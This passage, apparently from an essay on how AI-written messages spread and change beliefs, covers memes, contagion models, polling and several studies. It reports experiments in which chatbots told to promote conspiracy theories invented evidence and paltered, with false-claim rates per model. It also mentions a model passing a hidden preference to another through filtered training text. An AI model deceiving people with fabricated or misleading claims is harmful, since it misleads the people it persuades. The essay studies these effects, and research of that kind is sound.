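Rewriting can also change how certain a claim sounds, as when "may cause" becomes "causes". In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), this distortion grew by 9% to 20% when researchers made the models always pick the most likely next word, so developers can't remove it just by making the output less random. In a political message, losing a "may" could matter more than any change of tone, because it can turn a defensible claim into a false one.

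Long chains can damage facts as well. *Faithful, Not Corrective* (2026) mentions a study in which AI systems passed work to one another in stages, and accuracy collapsed within five stages. But Perez and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Chuang and colleagues, which found that groups of language models, unlike human groups, lean strongly toward factual information. If current assistants still lean this way, they would tend to favor the better-documented version of a story. In the tax example, that would be the version about the pipes, provided the repairs are real.

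Models can also drift when developers train them on text that earlier models wrote. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), five separate runs of repeated retraining became more alike over ten generations, as their grammar became more regular and their sentences less varied. The experiment used Llama 2, a model from 2023, and measured language, so it doesn't show that political content would converge too.

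Most of these chains consisted entirely of models, whereas in ordinary life an assistant rewrites a message that a person then reads, believes or doubts, and retells. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) comes closer to ordinary life, with chains in which people and AI agents shared the planning, writing, reviewing and revising of stories, but it is about how to divide creative work. Until someone runs mixed chains with political claims, we won't know whether assistants raise the 0.3 in the tax example, lower it or have no effect on it.

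### Does the truth have an advantage?

If the truth were an attractor, false claims would tend to lose ground as people discussed them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Costello had already shown that a chatbot can talk people out of conspiracy theories, and the new experiments also tested whether one can persuade people to believe them.

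Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating their confidence in it between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. The researchers randomly assigned them to a chatbot that argued for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the instructions allowed the chatbot to invent evidence. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments false and 2% true. The study had no control group, but in earlier experiments people who chatted about something unrelated had hardly changed their beliefs.

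| Chatbot | Change in belief when promoting the theory | Change in belief when debunking it | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

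Arguing for the truth had no consistent advantage. With GPT-4o, promotion and debunking worked about equally well unless the researchers required accuracy, and which worked better varied among the newer models. But debunking produced more very large changes. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

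People in the first experiment also rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger and more informative than the debunking chatbot's, and their trust in AI rose more after they talked with the promoting one. This may be because it agreed with something they already found half-plausible, while the debunking chatbot contradicted them. Costello and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which chatbot people rated higher across all four experiments, so the difference may not be reliable.

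OpenAI's safeguards on the standard GPT-4o made almost no difference, since it tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. But when GPT-5.2, one of the newer models tested, was told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory 62.5% of the time and refused outright 15.6% of the time. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points among people whose chatbot had been told to promote it.

The third experiment tested a much simpler safeguard, an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It cut the effect of promotion by about two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the chatbot did not promote the theory as instructed, often because it began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did promote the theory, its effect was about 7.6 points, 64% of the standard model's.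 On these figures, weaker arguments explain somewhat more of the reduction than the conversations in which the chatbot didn't promote the theory. The researchers had not preregistered this experiment, so it needs repeating.

Banning invented facts helped a lot here, although earlier experiments found that inventing facts didn't make a chatbot more persuasive about ordinary policies. The difference is probably that a policy usually has true facts on both sides, whereas a false conspiracy theory has few to support it. The accurate chatbot still raised belief by 4.6 points, partly by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context, a practice called paltering. A fact-checker who examined each sentence separately would find little to object to.

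If the AI had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants after the conversation that it might have misled them, and a second chatbot then rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. But the correction came within minutes and included an admission of deceit that a real propagandist would not make. The researchers did not survey participants again later, so we don't know whether the promoted beliefs would have lasted without a correction or whether a correction weeks later would still have worked.

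The fourth experiment provides rare evidence about how talking with a chatbot affects what people pass on to others. Before and after the conversation, 1,272 participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory and rated how likely they would be to share it. When the chatbot debunked the theory, the share of people who would post in favor of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. When the chatbot promoted the theory, the share who would post in favor rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4 with Gemini, but all three increases could be due to chance.

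In conversations where the chatbot followed its instructions, debunking changed posts about three times as much as promotion did. Differences in persuasion don't explain this, because the advantage was just as large among people whose beliefs had not moved in the chatbot's direction. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, where spreading a falsehood could damage their reputation.

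If that is right, two chatbots that change equally many minds could have very unequal effects on what everyone else hears. In the tax story, people who came to believe version A would speak up, while those who came to believe version B would often keep it to themselves. The share of tellings that are version A would then be higher than the share of people who believe it.

This result may not apply more widely. The posts were not published, for ethical reasons, and nobody else read them, so the experiment did not test whether they would persuade anyone. The participants also started out unsure. A committed believer may feel no embarrassment about sharing a theory, and in a group where most members believe it, a person risks their reputation by debunking it rather than by sharing it.

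### Are attractors named only after the fact?

Critics of attraction theory say that it explains nothing, and one saw "a certain tautology" in it. If an attractor is a form that ideas tend to take, then saying that a story settled on a form because that form is an attractor only repeats that the story settled there.

Scott-Phillips and colleagues accept that naming an attractor explains nothing, and reply that nobody should use the word as an explanation. The philosopher Karl Popper raised a similar worry about evolution, that "survival of the fittest" means only that survivors survive. Biologists avoid this circularity by giving a separate, testable reason why a trait helped an animal survive. Attraction theorists likewise have to give a separate, testable reason why people tend to change messages in one direction.

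Attraction theorists can easily find an explanation for a belief's popularity after the fact. For example, many people believe that genetically modified food is dangerous, and these theorists have proposed that this is because genetic modification conflicts with intuitive ideas about the essence of living things. That could be true, but they already knew the belief was common when they looked for a reason.

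Olivier Morin's study of portraits is more convincing because its prediction came from evidence outside the history of art, so the portraits could have proved it wrong. Psychologists had shown that a direct gaze catches people's attention more than an averted one. Morin reasoned that portraits should therefore increasingly show people looking at the viewer, wherever custom left painters free to choose. Portraits in Renaissance Europe and in Korea under the Joseon dynasty gradually did so.

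Other critics worry that the theory's terms are too broad. In *If we are all cultural Darwinians what's the fuss about?*, Acerbi and Mesoudi (2015) note that the theory's supporters count anything that changes culture as a cause of attraction, which would make every cultural change an instance of attraction. In *What are cultural attractors?*, Buskell (2017) finds four different meanings of "attractor" in the literature, including the form people tend to produce when they rebuild an idea and the form a population settles on.

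Whom people choose to learn from can outweigh how they change what they learn, as Buskell shows with a model of smoking by Claidière and Sperber. In the model, people prefer to learn from those who smoke ten cigarettes a day, but tend to shift whatever habit they pick up toward five or twenty-five. The population gathers around five and twenty-five if people choose whom to learn from at random, but around ten if their preference for ten-a-day smokers is strong enough. By the same reasoning, a source that people strongly prefer could keep opinion from drifting where retelling would otherwise take it, for as long as people kept going back to that source.

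Buskell's later objection, in *Looking for Middle Ground in Cultural Attraction Theory*, is harder to answer. Almost anything can affect how people retell an idea, and the theory gives little help in deciding which causes will matter in a new case. Its best results concern subjects like portraits and folktales, where people have little at stake in choosing one form over another. Voters may have more at stake in a tax, and so may resist a catchier version of a story about it.

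Researchers studying AI persuasion should therefore measure the lean before they predict the outcome. In the tax example, calling version B an attractor would add nothing, because the two probabilities already explain the outcome. A researcher could estimate them from how people retell other stories about local government, and then predict what will happen to this one. Perez and colleagues did something similar with their models. They estimated the resting points from the first ten rewrites, compared them with the texts after fifty, and judged by eye that the predictions held up.

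## Is it right to think of AI messages as memes or viruses?

The models of conformity, prestige and retelling start from how people learn. A more popular picture starts from the ideas and treats them as things that reproduce. The biologist Richard Dawkins (1976) named this picture in *Memes*, a chapter of *The Selfish Gene*.

Dawkins argued that evolution needs only replicators, things that copy themselves with occasional errors and unequal success. Genes are replicators, and Dawkins thought human culture had produced another kind, the meme. Memes such as tunes, catchphrases, fashions and ways of making pots pass from brain to brain when people imitate one another. They compete for people's time, for airtime and for newspaper columns. The most successful memes last a long time, and people copy them often and accurately. Dawkins called memes "selfish" only as a figure of speech, as he did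 with genes.

The main prediction of the meme view is that an idea can spread without being true, useful or good for the people who hold it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1990), in *Memes and the Exploitation of Imagination*, gave the example of "It Takes Two to Tango", a tune he disliked but caught himself humming. He also pointed out that believers in a conspiracy theory can explain a lack of evidence by saying that the conspirators hid it. He therefore expected such theories to persist, other things being equal, whether or not they were true. But he thought that, with luck, most popular ideas spread because people value them, and that the concept of memes is worth using only if it helps explain the exceptions.

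In *Gene and Meme*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore (2018) defines a meme as whatever people imitate. She cites experiments in which children and chimpanzees watched someone open a box using some plainly pointless steps. When the box was transparent, the chimpanzees skipped those steps but the children copied them. Blackmore argues that when a species copies this indiscriminately, its culture can evolve in ways that don't benefit anyone.

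But dual inheritance theory makes the same prediction without memes. The Italian women who chose smaller families adopted a preference that left them with fewer descendants, and learning from peers is enough to explain how it spread. So examples of useless or harmful ideas that become popular can't show that memes exist.

### Copied or worked out afresh?

Dan Sperber (2000), in *An objection to the memetic approach to culture*, argued that two ideas can be nearly identical, and one can cause the other, without the second being a copy. It counts as a copy only if the information that makes the two alike comes from the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a guest who enjoys a slice of Victoria sponge, which prompts them to go home and bake one from a recipe they already knew.

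Sperber also compared two drawings. When people copy a random scribble, each version is a little further from the first, but when they copy a slightly crooked five-pointed star, they recognize it and draw a regular star, so the crookedness disappears. Dawkins thinks this supports the idea of memes, because familiar shapes make copying more accurate. To test the two views, we could ask people to copy a star with one arm deliberately drawn short. The short arm should survive if they are copying the drawing and disappear if they are drawing the star they already know.

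Suppose a bot posts that a new tax will enrich the mayor's friends, and residents of the town start saying so too. They may have thought for years that the mayor was corrupt. If a campaign took the post for a powerful meme and reused it in a town that trusts its mayor, the post would probably work less well, because much of its effect came from what people in the first town already believed. The anthropologist Scott Atran goes further in *The Trouble with Memes*, arguing that accurate transmission of culture is the exception.

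In 1976 Dawkins admitted to being on "shaky ground" about how accurately memes are copied. He answered that biologists who accept Darwin's theory share its essentials without carrying identical copies of Darwin's words, and that those essentials are the meme. This explains how two people can agree, but it doesn't show that one copied the essentials from the other, which is the point Sperber disputes.

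### Where does one idea end and the next begin?

Genes come in fairly distinct units, but it is hard to say how many memes there are in a symphony. Dawkins's practical rule was to count two memes if some people believe one part of a theory without the other, and one if almost everyone who believes one part also believes the other. The anthropologist Adam Kuper objected that an idea about God can't be separated from the rest of the religion it belongs to. Defenders of memes answer that a gene's effects also depend on other genes. This is a fair reply, because units can interact and still be distinct.

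Beliefs are difficult to count one at a time because they are connected. In the first conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, a chatbot that argued against one theory also weakened belief in others that the conversation had not covered. Measuring only belief in the first theory would have missed part of the chatbot's effect.

Ideas also seldom come from a single source. A voter may come to oppose a tax after hearing from a chatbot, a brother and a newspaper, and nobody could then say which of the three the opinion was copied from. A randomized experiment can still estimate the chatbot's average effect by comparing groups of people, without tracing where each person's opinion came from.

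### Does calling an idea "fit" explain anything?

Calling a meme "fit" because it spread is circular, as is explaining a story's success by calling it an attractor. Dennett acknowledged that "Meme X spread among the people because X was a good replicator" is a tautology. An explanation needs a separate reason why people would pass the idea on. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that for a fashion, this reason will probably be ordinary consumer psychology, and that the word "meme" will add nothing.

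Dennett's remark about conspiracy theories can be tested because it does supply a separate reason. If he is right, theories with a ready explanation for missing evidence should be harder to debunk than theories without one. A chatbot has durably weakened belief in conspiracy theories, so any protection such an explanation gives is far from complete. A proper test would compare the two kinds directly.

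Later versions of the idea are looser and therefore harder to test. *Mental Evolution* (2017), a review of a later book by Dennett, argues that his broad concepts sometimes make it hard to say what the theory claims about the world. Blackmore's definition has a similar problem. If a meme is whatever people imitate, then memes certainly exist, but we learn nothing about which ones will spread.

### Cultural evolution without memes

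Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson argued that culture can evolve even if ideas aren't discrete and people don't copy them exactly. They argued that evolutionary models of culture need only some tendency for people to resemble those they learn from, and a rule for how the learning works. In the model of a shared AI assistant, for example, people shifted partway toward what they heard, with no discrete ideas or exact copying.

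Henrich and Boyd's 2002 model shows how a population can preserve a belief even when its members learn it inaccurately. Suppose 90% of a town holds view A, and newcomers misread a resident's view one time in ten. If each newcomer learns from one resident, the share of newcomers who adopt A is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%. After newcomers have replaced all the residents ten times, the share falls to 54%.

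Now suppose each newcomer listens to three residents, misreads each of them just as often, and adopts whatever view most of them seemed to hold. If *q* is the chance of hearing any one resident as a supporter of A, the chance of hearing at least two out of three that way is

3*q*² − 2*q*³

With *q* at 82%, this gives 91%, and support settles at about 94% over further rounds. Individuals make as many mistakes as before, but the other two residents usually outvote a mistake about one.

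This depends on strong conformity. With the mild conformity used in earlier examples (*D* = 0.2), a majority would survive only if newcomers misread fewer than about 4.5% of residents. Experiments have given conflicting results on how conformist people are, so the model shows that a culture can last without accurate copying, but not that most beliefs last this way. Other biases, such as a preference for learning from successful people, could have the same effect as conformity.

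The objections to memes therefore do not refute dual inheritance theory, the approach of Boyd and Richerson. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that meme theory has remained popular with the public but never became well established in science, where dual inheritance theory has done far better.

### Do beliefs spread like infections?

The comparison with viruses is as old as the idea of the meme. Dawkins quotes a colleague, Nicholas Humphrey, who said that planting a meme in someone's mind turns the brain into a vehicle for spreading it, much as a virus uses a cell. A person can accept either idea without the other, because the virus comparison is mainly about how many contacts it takes to pass something on.

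Sociologists distinguish two cases. In a simple contagion, contact with one carrier can be enough. In a complex contagion, people need contact with two or more. Centola and Macy (2007), in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties*, stress that what matters is the number of sources, not the number of exposures. If each exposure to a disease carries a probability *P* of infection, the chance of catching it after *E* exposures is

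1 − (1 − *P*)^*E*

If *P*, the chance of infection per exposure, is 1%, a hundred exposures give a 63% chance of infection, whether they come from one carrier or a hundred. In a complex contagion, repeated exposure to a single carrier is never enough to infect someone.

A football score is a simple contagion because people can repeat it after hearing it once. But doctors hesitated to adopt new treatments until they saw colleagues using them. Centola and Macy give four reasons people may wait for several sources. A strange story is more credible when it comes from different people, and an unusual choice seems more legitimate once friends have made it. Some actions, such as joining a strike, are worth more when others take part. Excitement also builds in a crowd.

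The distinction changes how a campaign should use mass-produced messages. Suppose a campaign in a country of 10 million adults can arrange a million contacts, each between one adult and a different automated account.

| How the campaign uses its contacts | Adults who meet at least one account | Adults who meet at least two |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | 952,000 | 47,000 |
| Two contacts each for 500,000 adults | 500,000 | 500,000 |

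Scattering the messages reaches almost twice as many people as concentrating them if one contact can persuade someone, but concentrating them reaches more than ten times as many if people need two contacts.

Automation makes it easy for a campaign to supply several apparent sources. These could add credibility, as long as readers take the accounts for independent people. They are much less likely to add legitimacy, because people look to their friends for that.

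Centola and Macy also concluded that complex contagions spread poorly along "long ties", the acquaintances who link distant groups. One acquaintance can't supply the second source, so a complex contagion needs several links between the same two groups. *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions* (2018) found the opposite in a model where people occasionally adopt something before they have the usual number of sources. A few early adopters are then enough to start the contagion in a distant group. Even if political beliefs are complex contagions, they may still reach isolated communities.

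### Which kind of contagion is a political belief?

*Direct and Indirect Influence on Likes in Social Media* (2026) summarizes research in which political hashtags needed reinforcement from several sources to spread, while more ordinary content often spread after a single exposure. *Social Norm Diffusion in Societies* (2026) links this need for reinforcement, called complex contagion, to behavior that is burdensome or risky. Using a political hashtag in front of friends and relatives fits that description better than changing one's mind in private, so evidence about hashtags may overstate how many sources people need to hear from before they adopt a private belief.

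The answer also seems to depend on what a person already believes. *Conspiracy Theory Rabbit Holes Emerge via Interacting Contagions* (Tschofenig, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 7.6 million tweets by 7,416 people from the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic. For each of 15 conspiracy theories, it recorded when each person first endorsed the theory and how many accounts in their network had shared it in the previous two weeks. Additional sharers soon stopped affecting whether a person endorsed their first theory, but they kept raising the chance of endorsing later ones, which was almost twice as high with four or more sharers as with one.

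Right after endorsing a first theory, people were nearly 20 times as likely to endorse another as people who had endorsed none. This higher likelihood lasted about 17 days after the first theory and 38 days after the seventh. People were slower to endorse a theory on a new subject, but once they did, they soon endorsed others like it.

Tschofenig and colleagues compared several simulations, and the best match was one in which each theory changes a person's beliefs and makes similar theories more acceptable. That is plausible, but someone who spends an evening reading about one theory may post about several, so part of the twentyfold jump could be a burst of interest. The researchers found these people through the hashtags #coronahoax and #virushoax, so the figures may not apply to people who would never use those hashtags.

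*Structural balance in complex networks* (2026) describes models with a similar result, in which a person with settled beliefs resists a conflicting message until enough neighbors support it, and then the chance of changing rises sharply. The same AI-written post could therefore need only one source to persuade a reader whose beliefs it fits, but many to persuade a reader whose beliefs it contradicts. Comparing the post to a virus with a single infection rate will mispredict how both readers respond.

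### Are people gullible?

Unlike viruses, claims take hold only if people accept them. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are good at deciding whom and what to believe. They compare a claim with what they already know, consider whether the speaker is competent and honest, and judge the reasons offered. Psychologists call these habits epistemic vigilance. Alberto Acerbi draws on the same research to argue that alarm about online misinformation is overstated. If they are right, producing more messages won't by itself persuade more people. Even Dennett allowed that people have something like an immune system against bad memes, which includes ignoring whole publications.

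In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Mercier applied this view to generative AI. They judged three fears overblown: that AI would increase the quantity of misinformation, improve its quality, and tailor it to individuals. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects many people had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more than AI. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, Simon says the aim is to add skepticism to the debate, not to dismiss every concern.

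Later experiments support the judgments about quantity and tailoring. Producing more messages achieves little when nobody is paying attention, and tailoring hardly made chatbots more persuasive. The judgment about quality now looks weaker, because researchers have shown since 2023 that AI can persuade people better than champion debaters do. The 2024 elections took place before chatbots that good were in wide use.

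The best evidence against relying on vigilance is that people were barely more suspicious of persuaders who wrote more falsehoods, and that chatbots raised belief in conspiracy theories even when many of the chatbots' claims were false. These people were vigilant in one sense, since they responded to reasons. But they couldn't check the facts behind those reasons in the few minutes they had, and a chatbot can give unfounded reasons as fluently as sound ones.

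Vigilance also depends on what a person already believes. Someone who judges claims by how well they fit their existing beliefs will accept more conspiracy theories after accepting one, without becoming any less careful. This may have happened to the people Tschofenig and colleagues studied. The national average for misinformation can be low even if a small group encounters and believes a great deal of it.

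Still, eight weeks of stealth persuasion had only a tiny effect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public is defenseless. The skeptics are probably right about floods of unwanted posts, but their case is weakest for long conversations that people choose to start.

### Text that machines copy exactly

The meme comparison works best for text that people or programs copy word for word. A pasted slogan or a reposted screenshot passes Sperber's test, because every feature of the copy comes from the original. Dennett mentions chain letters that threaten anyone who breaks the chain. The threat gives people a reason to copy the letter, and we can identify that reason before seeing how far the letter spreads, so calling the letter "fit" is not circular.

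Blackmore includes printed books and digital files among memes that people copy with high accuracy. She also suggests that another kind of replicator may be emerging, which she calls "tremes". These are pieces of digital information that machines copy, vary and select without human control. A bot network that reposts whatever gets the most clicks has some of these features. If it also varied the posts, their wording could evolve to attract clicks even if nobody intended it. But someone usually owns the bots and can change what they select for, so few such networks would be free of human control.

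The comparison with memes is weaker for AI systems that paraphrase, including swarms of AI agents, because they change the text each time. It better fits the crude bots that posted the same sentence thousands of times.

Even exact copying reproduces only the text. Dennett pointed out that thousands of copies of a book can vanish almost without trace, because an idea must spend some time in a human mind to survive, and minds are scarce.

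### What people miscount

Dawkins suggested measuring the success of a scientific idea by how often journals mention it, a tune by how many people whistle it, and a style of shoe by its sales. Sales are the best of these measures because buyers have to pay, and mentions are the worst because scientists also mention ideas to refute them. Forecasts about AI propaganda that treat messages as memes or viruses tend to rely on the weaker kinds of measure.

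If bots post ten million messages, that number measures only their output. The number of views is more informative, but a million views could mean that a million people saw a message once or that 50,000 people saw it twenty times. If people need several independent sources to be persuaded, neither audience may have had enough of them, because all the views can come from one account's posts. A simple epidemic model would still predict many converts, because it treats each view as a chance of infection and multiplies a small probability by a very large number of views.

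It is easy to mistake sharing for belief, because people use the same words and hashtags to endorse a conspiracy theory, mock it or report on it. Tschofenig and colleagues therefore used language models to identify the tweets that endorsed one, and checked the results against human judgments. Suppose that 10,000 posts a week mention a theory, and 4,000 of them endorse it. If the other 6,000 double because more people are making fun of it, mentions rise by 60% even though no one new believes the theory.

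What people share can also understate how much their beliefs change. When Costello and colleagues had chatbots promote conspiracy theories, people's belief in the theories clearly rose, but their willingness to post in favor of them did not clearly rise. A forecaster who tracked only what people shared could have missed most of the change in belief.

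## Are whole populations already shifting, and could we tell?

Investigators know roughly what change to look for from a campaign, because it has a sponsor, a message and usually an end date, but everyday use of AI has none of these. Millions of people ask assistants to explain the news, tidy up their emails and settle arguments, and slanted answers could change what they believe even if nobody intended it. This effect could outlast any campaign, because people keep asking new questions. So far, researchers have found clear traces of AI in how people write and speak, but much weaker evidence that it has changed what whole populations believe.

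### Machine culture

*Machine Culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines machine culture as culture that machines generate or mediate, and argues that AI affects all three processes by which culture evolves. AI adds to variation, the stock of different ideas and practices, for example when an assistant suggests an argument for the town's tax that no resident had thought of. It takes part in transmission when residents learn about the tax from an assistant. It also affects selection, for example when a social media feed determines which residents' posts the others see. People also select among machines by choosing which ones to use and by rating their answers during training.

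The framework suggests where to look for change but doesn't predict its direction. Brinkmann and colleagues call their list of possible effects "tentative", and it includes some opposite effects. AI might amplify human biases or reduce them. It might help revive a dying language, or weaken a small one if people edit their writing with a model trained on little text in that language.

Their clearest example of a population that has already changed is professional Go players. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. When researchers used a stronger program to grade professionals' moves, they found that the quality of play rose very little between 1950 and 2016, then improved suddenly. Players copied some of AlphaGo's strategies, but they also began to play moves unlike those of AlphaGo or earlier humans.

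This was a change in what people did, and researchers could detect it because the conditions were unusually good. Go has written records of past games, a program can grade each move, and AlphaGo arrived on a known date. Political opinion has no comparable record, and people adopted AI assistants gradually.

### Words that people picked up from machines

Language models overuse certain words, which researchers can use to track the models' influence. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined the full text of 2.5 million papers and found slightly over a thousand words whose frequency had probably changed because of the models' arrival. Words such as "underscore" became more common, while plain ones such as "good" and "happen" became less common. "Delve" was almost absent before 2023, peaked in 2024 and fell sharply in 2025, probably because developers had updated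 their models and readers had learned to spot the word.

Many scientists let a model edit their papers, so these counts partly measure how many people use the tool. Speech is better evidence that people have learned something from it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a study of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which the use of "delve", "meticulous" and "intricacies" rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release. Another study found the same trend in 22 million words of unscripted podcast speech. Someone who says "delve" without a script has presumably learned it from a chatbot or from other people who had.

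The models' habits may in turn come from the people who rated their answers during training, which would fit the pattern of overuse. If so, the tastes of a small group of raters have spread through a few models to speakers around the world, a case of one-to-many transmission.

News writing has changed in many languages. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave a small version of GPT-4.1 the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language and compared its endings with the real ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. Juzek then tracked the 20 words the model overused most in each language in published news. From 2020–2021 to 2023–2024, these words became 15.1% more common on average, while comparison words became 4.5% less common. The overused words rose in 26 languages and fell in 8. Some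 of the later articles may be partly AI-written, so the rise doesn't show how much journalists' own habits changed.

All of these results are about how people express themselves. A reporter who writes that the mayor "emphasized" something has not necessarily changed their mind about the mayor. Word choice could affect readers' beliefs, since "emphasized" makes a statement sound firmer than "claimed" does, but we can't detect that effect by counting words.

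### Do users' opinions converge?

Experiments come closer to measuring belief because they ask people what they think. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people prepared for a group discussion of policy in one of three ways. During the discussion, the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group shrank by 0.56 points after AI-guided reflection, 0.45 after a static version of the exercise and 0.37 in the control group. Yet over the whole experiment, individuals' opinions moved by almost the same amount in the three conditions (0.73, 0.76 and 0.79 points). The AI may therefore have affected the direction in which opinions moved more than the distance.

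In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people's decisions across 30 tasks became more alike after they talked with an AI. Most of the 249 experts surveyed for the paper had predicted that chatbots would push people apart by confirming what each person already thinks. The conversations had no detectable effect on how far apart people were in their confidence, so decisions can converge without clear evidence that the beliefs behind them have converged too.

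When Wu and colleagues showed people an AI's response to a question of opinion, agreement with the AI rose from 50% to 65.2%. Suppose an assistant gave everyone the same response. Two people picked at random agree with each other if both side with the assistant or both reject it, so the chance that they agree would rise from 50% to about 55% (0.652² + 0.348²). That is a measurable convergence in stated belief, but people answered right after reading the response, and in other experiments such effects often fade.

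Looking at individual users can also miss a change in the group. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), people discussed controversial political topics in small groups while an AI suggested messages. A person's use of the suggestions was unrelated to the change in the diversity of opinion around them. The researchers think the suggestions acted through the network as a whole, which is plausible because everyone in a group reads the messages an AI helped one member write.

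### A web that machines increasingly write

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained text that AI had written or edited in August 2026. They analyzed 5.1 million pages and corrected for their AI detectors' errors, partly by testing the detectors on pages from before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

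This figure measures what is available to read, which may differ greatly from what people actually read. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages from the least connected sites, which include those of a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder. It appeared on 11.6% of pages from the most central sites, such as those of the Internet Archive and the European Union. The two least connected groups of sites accounted for almost four-fifths of the growth.

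We also can't compare the 24% with the few percent of voices that could convert everyone in the conformity model, because every machine in that model argues for the same belief. Dog walkers who use AI to polish their price lists aren't promoting a shared belief, and an owner who uses AI to correct a page's grammar may not change its claims at all.

The web is also a main source of training text, so today's AI writing will help shape tomorrow's models. Removing objectionable passages may not prevent this. Guilbeault and colleagues describe an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a model with a particular preference produced text on an unrelated subject, such as sequences of numbers. A second model trained on that text acquired the preference, even after aggressive filtering had removed every reference to it. Such a transfer would change people's beliefs only if they then adopted the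 model's preference.

### Why ordinary polls would miss a small change

The obvious way to look for a shift in belief is to poll the public twice. Suppose support for a policy is *p*₁ in the first poll and *p*₂ in the second, and each poll questions a new random sample. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, each poll needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

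respondents. The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of success, which statisticians call power.

| Change from 50% support | Respondents needed in each poll |
|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 |
| 2 points | 9,800 |
| 1 point | 39,000 |
| 0.3 points | 436,000 |

The last row shows how much opinion would change if 30% of the public used an assistant and it won over 1% of them, as in the earlier example of a close vote. A typical poll of 1,000 people could reliably detect only changes of about six points or more.

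Larger samples don't show what caused a change in opinion. A recession, a scandal or a new party leader can move opinion by several points in the same months, which is also why we can learn so little about AI advertising from the 2026 midterm results. If a poll's bias stays constant, it cancels out when we compare two waves. But if supporters of the policy become more willing to answer surveys, the second poll will show a rise in support even though nobody has changed their mind.

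AI could also make polls show a change in opinion that hasn't happened. Guilbeault and colleagues note that artificial respondents now pass standard survey quality checks at high rates. If they supplied 2% of the answers in the second poll and all favored the policy, measured support would rise from 50% to 51% (0.98 × 50% + 2%). An online survey of 39,000 people would be large enough to detect that rise, even though real support had stayed at 50%.

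### Better ways to look

Interviewing the same people twice makes chance differences between samples much smaller. If one person in ten switches sides between the surveys, in either direction, detecting a net change of one point takes about 7,800 people instead of two samples of 39,000. If participants agreed, researchers could also link their answers to logs of what they asked an assistant. Most users might never have mentioned the policy, like many subjects in the stealth persuasion experiment, and researchers could use the logs to find those who had.

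But comparing people who discussed the policy with people who didn't would still be misleading. Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025), in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, had 1,000 people talk with assistants that held different opinions. People preferred the assistants that agreed with them and found them more trustworthy and persuasive. Users of a left-leaning assistant may therefore have chosen it because they already leaned left. Interviewing the same people repeatedly lets researchers remove differences that were there from the start, but someone who is already turning against a tax may begin asking a chatbot about it, and the conversation will then look like the cause.

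A company could settle the direction of causation by releasing a new version of its assistant to different regions at different times, in random order. If opinion shifted first in the regions that got the new version first, the assistant would be the likely cause. Han and colleagues call for field data and for A/B tests, in which a platform gives different users different versions. Ordinary A/B tests assign versions to individuals, so people with the old version may hear the new version's arguments from friends, which makes the two groups more alike. Assigning versions to whole regions means more friends have the same version, so the test can also capture the effect of people passing the arguments on.

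The drawback is that local news also shifts opinion differently in each region. If those shifts vary across regions with a standard deviation of one point during the trial, detecting a one-point effect would require about 16 regions (2 × 2.8²) with the new version and 16 with the old one, however many people the researchers interviewed in each.

Researchers also need to know what the assistant was telling people, which they could learn by regularly auditing its answers through accounts with different political histories. Suppose the audits found that answers about the tax became more favorable in March while answers about parking did not change. If those answers influence opinion, views on the tax should shift in the regions that got the new version, and views on parking should not. If both shifted, something other than the answers would probably be responsible.

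### What simulations add

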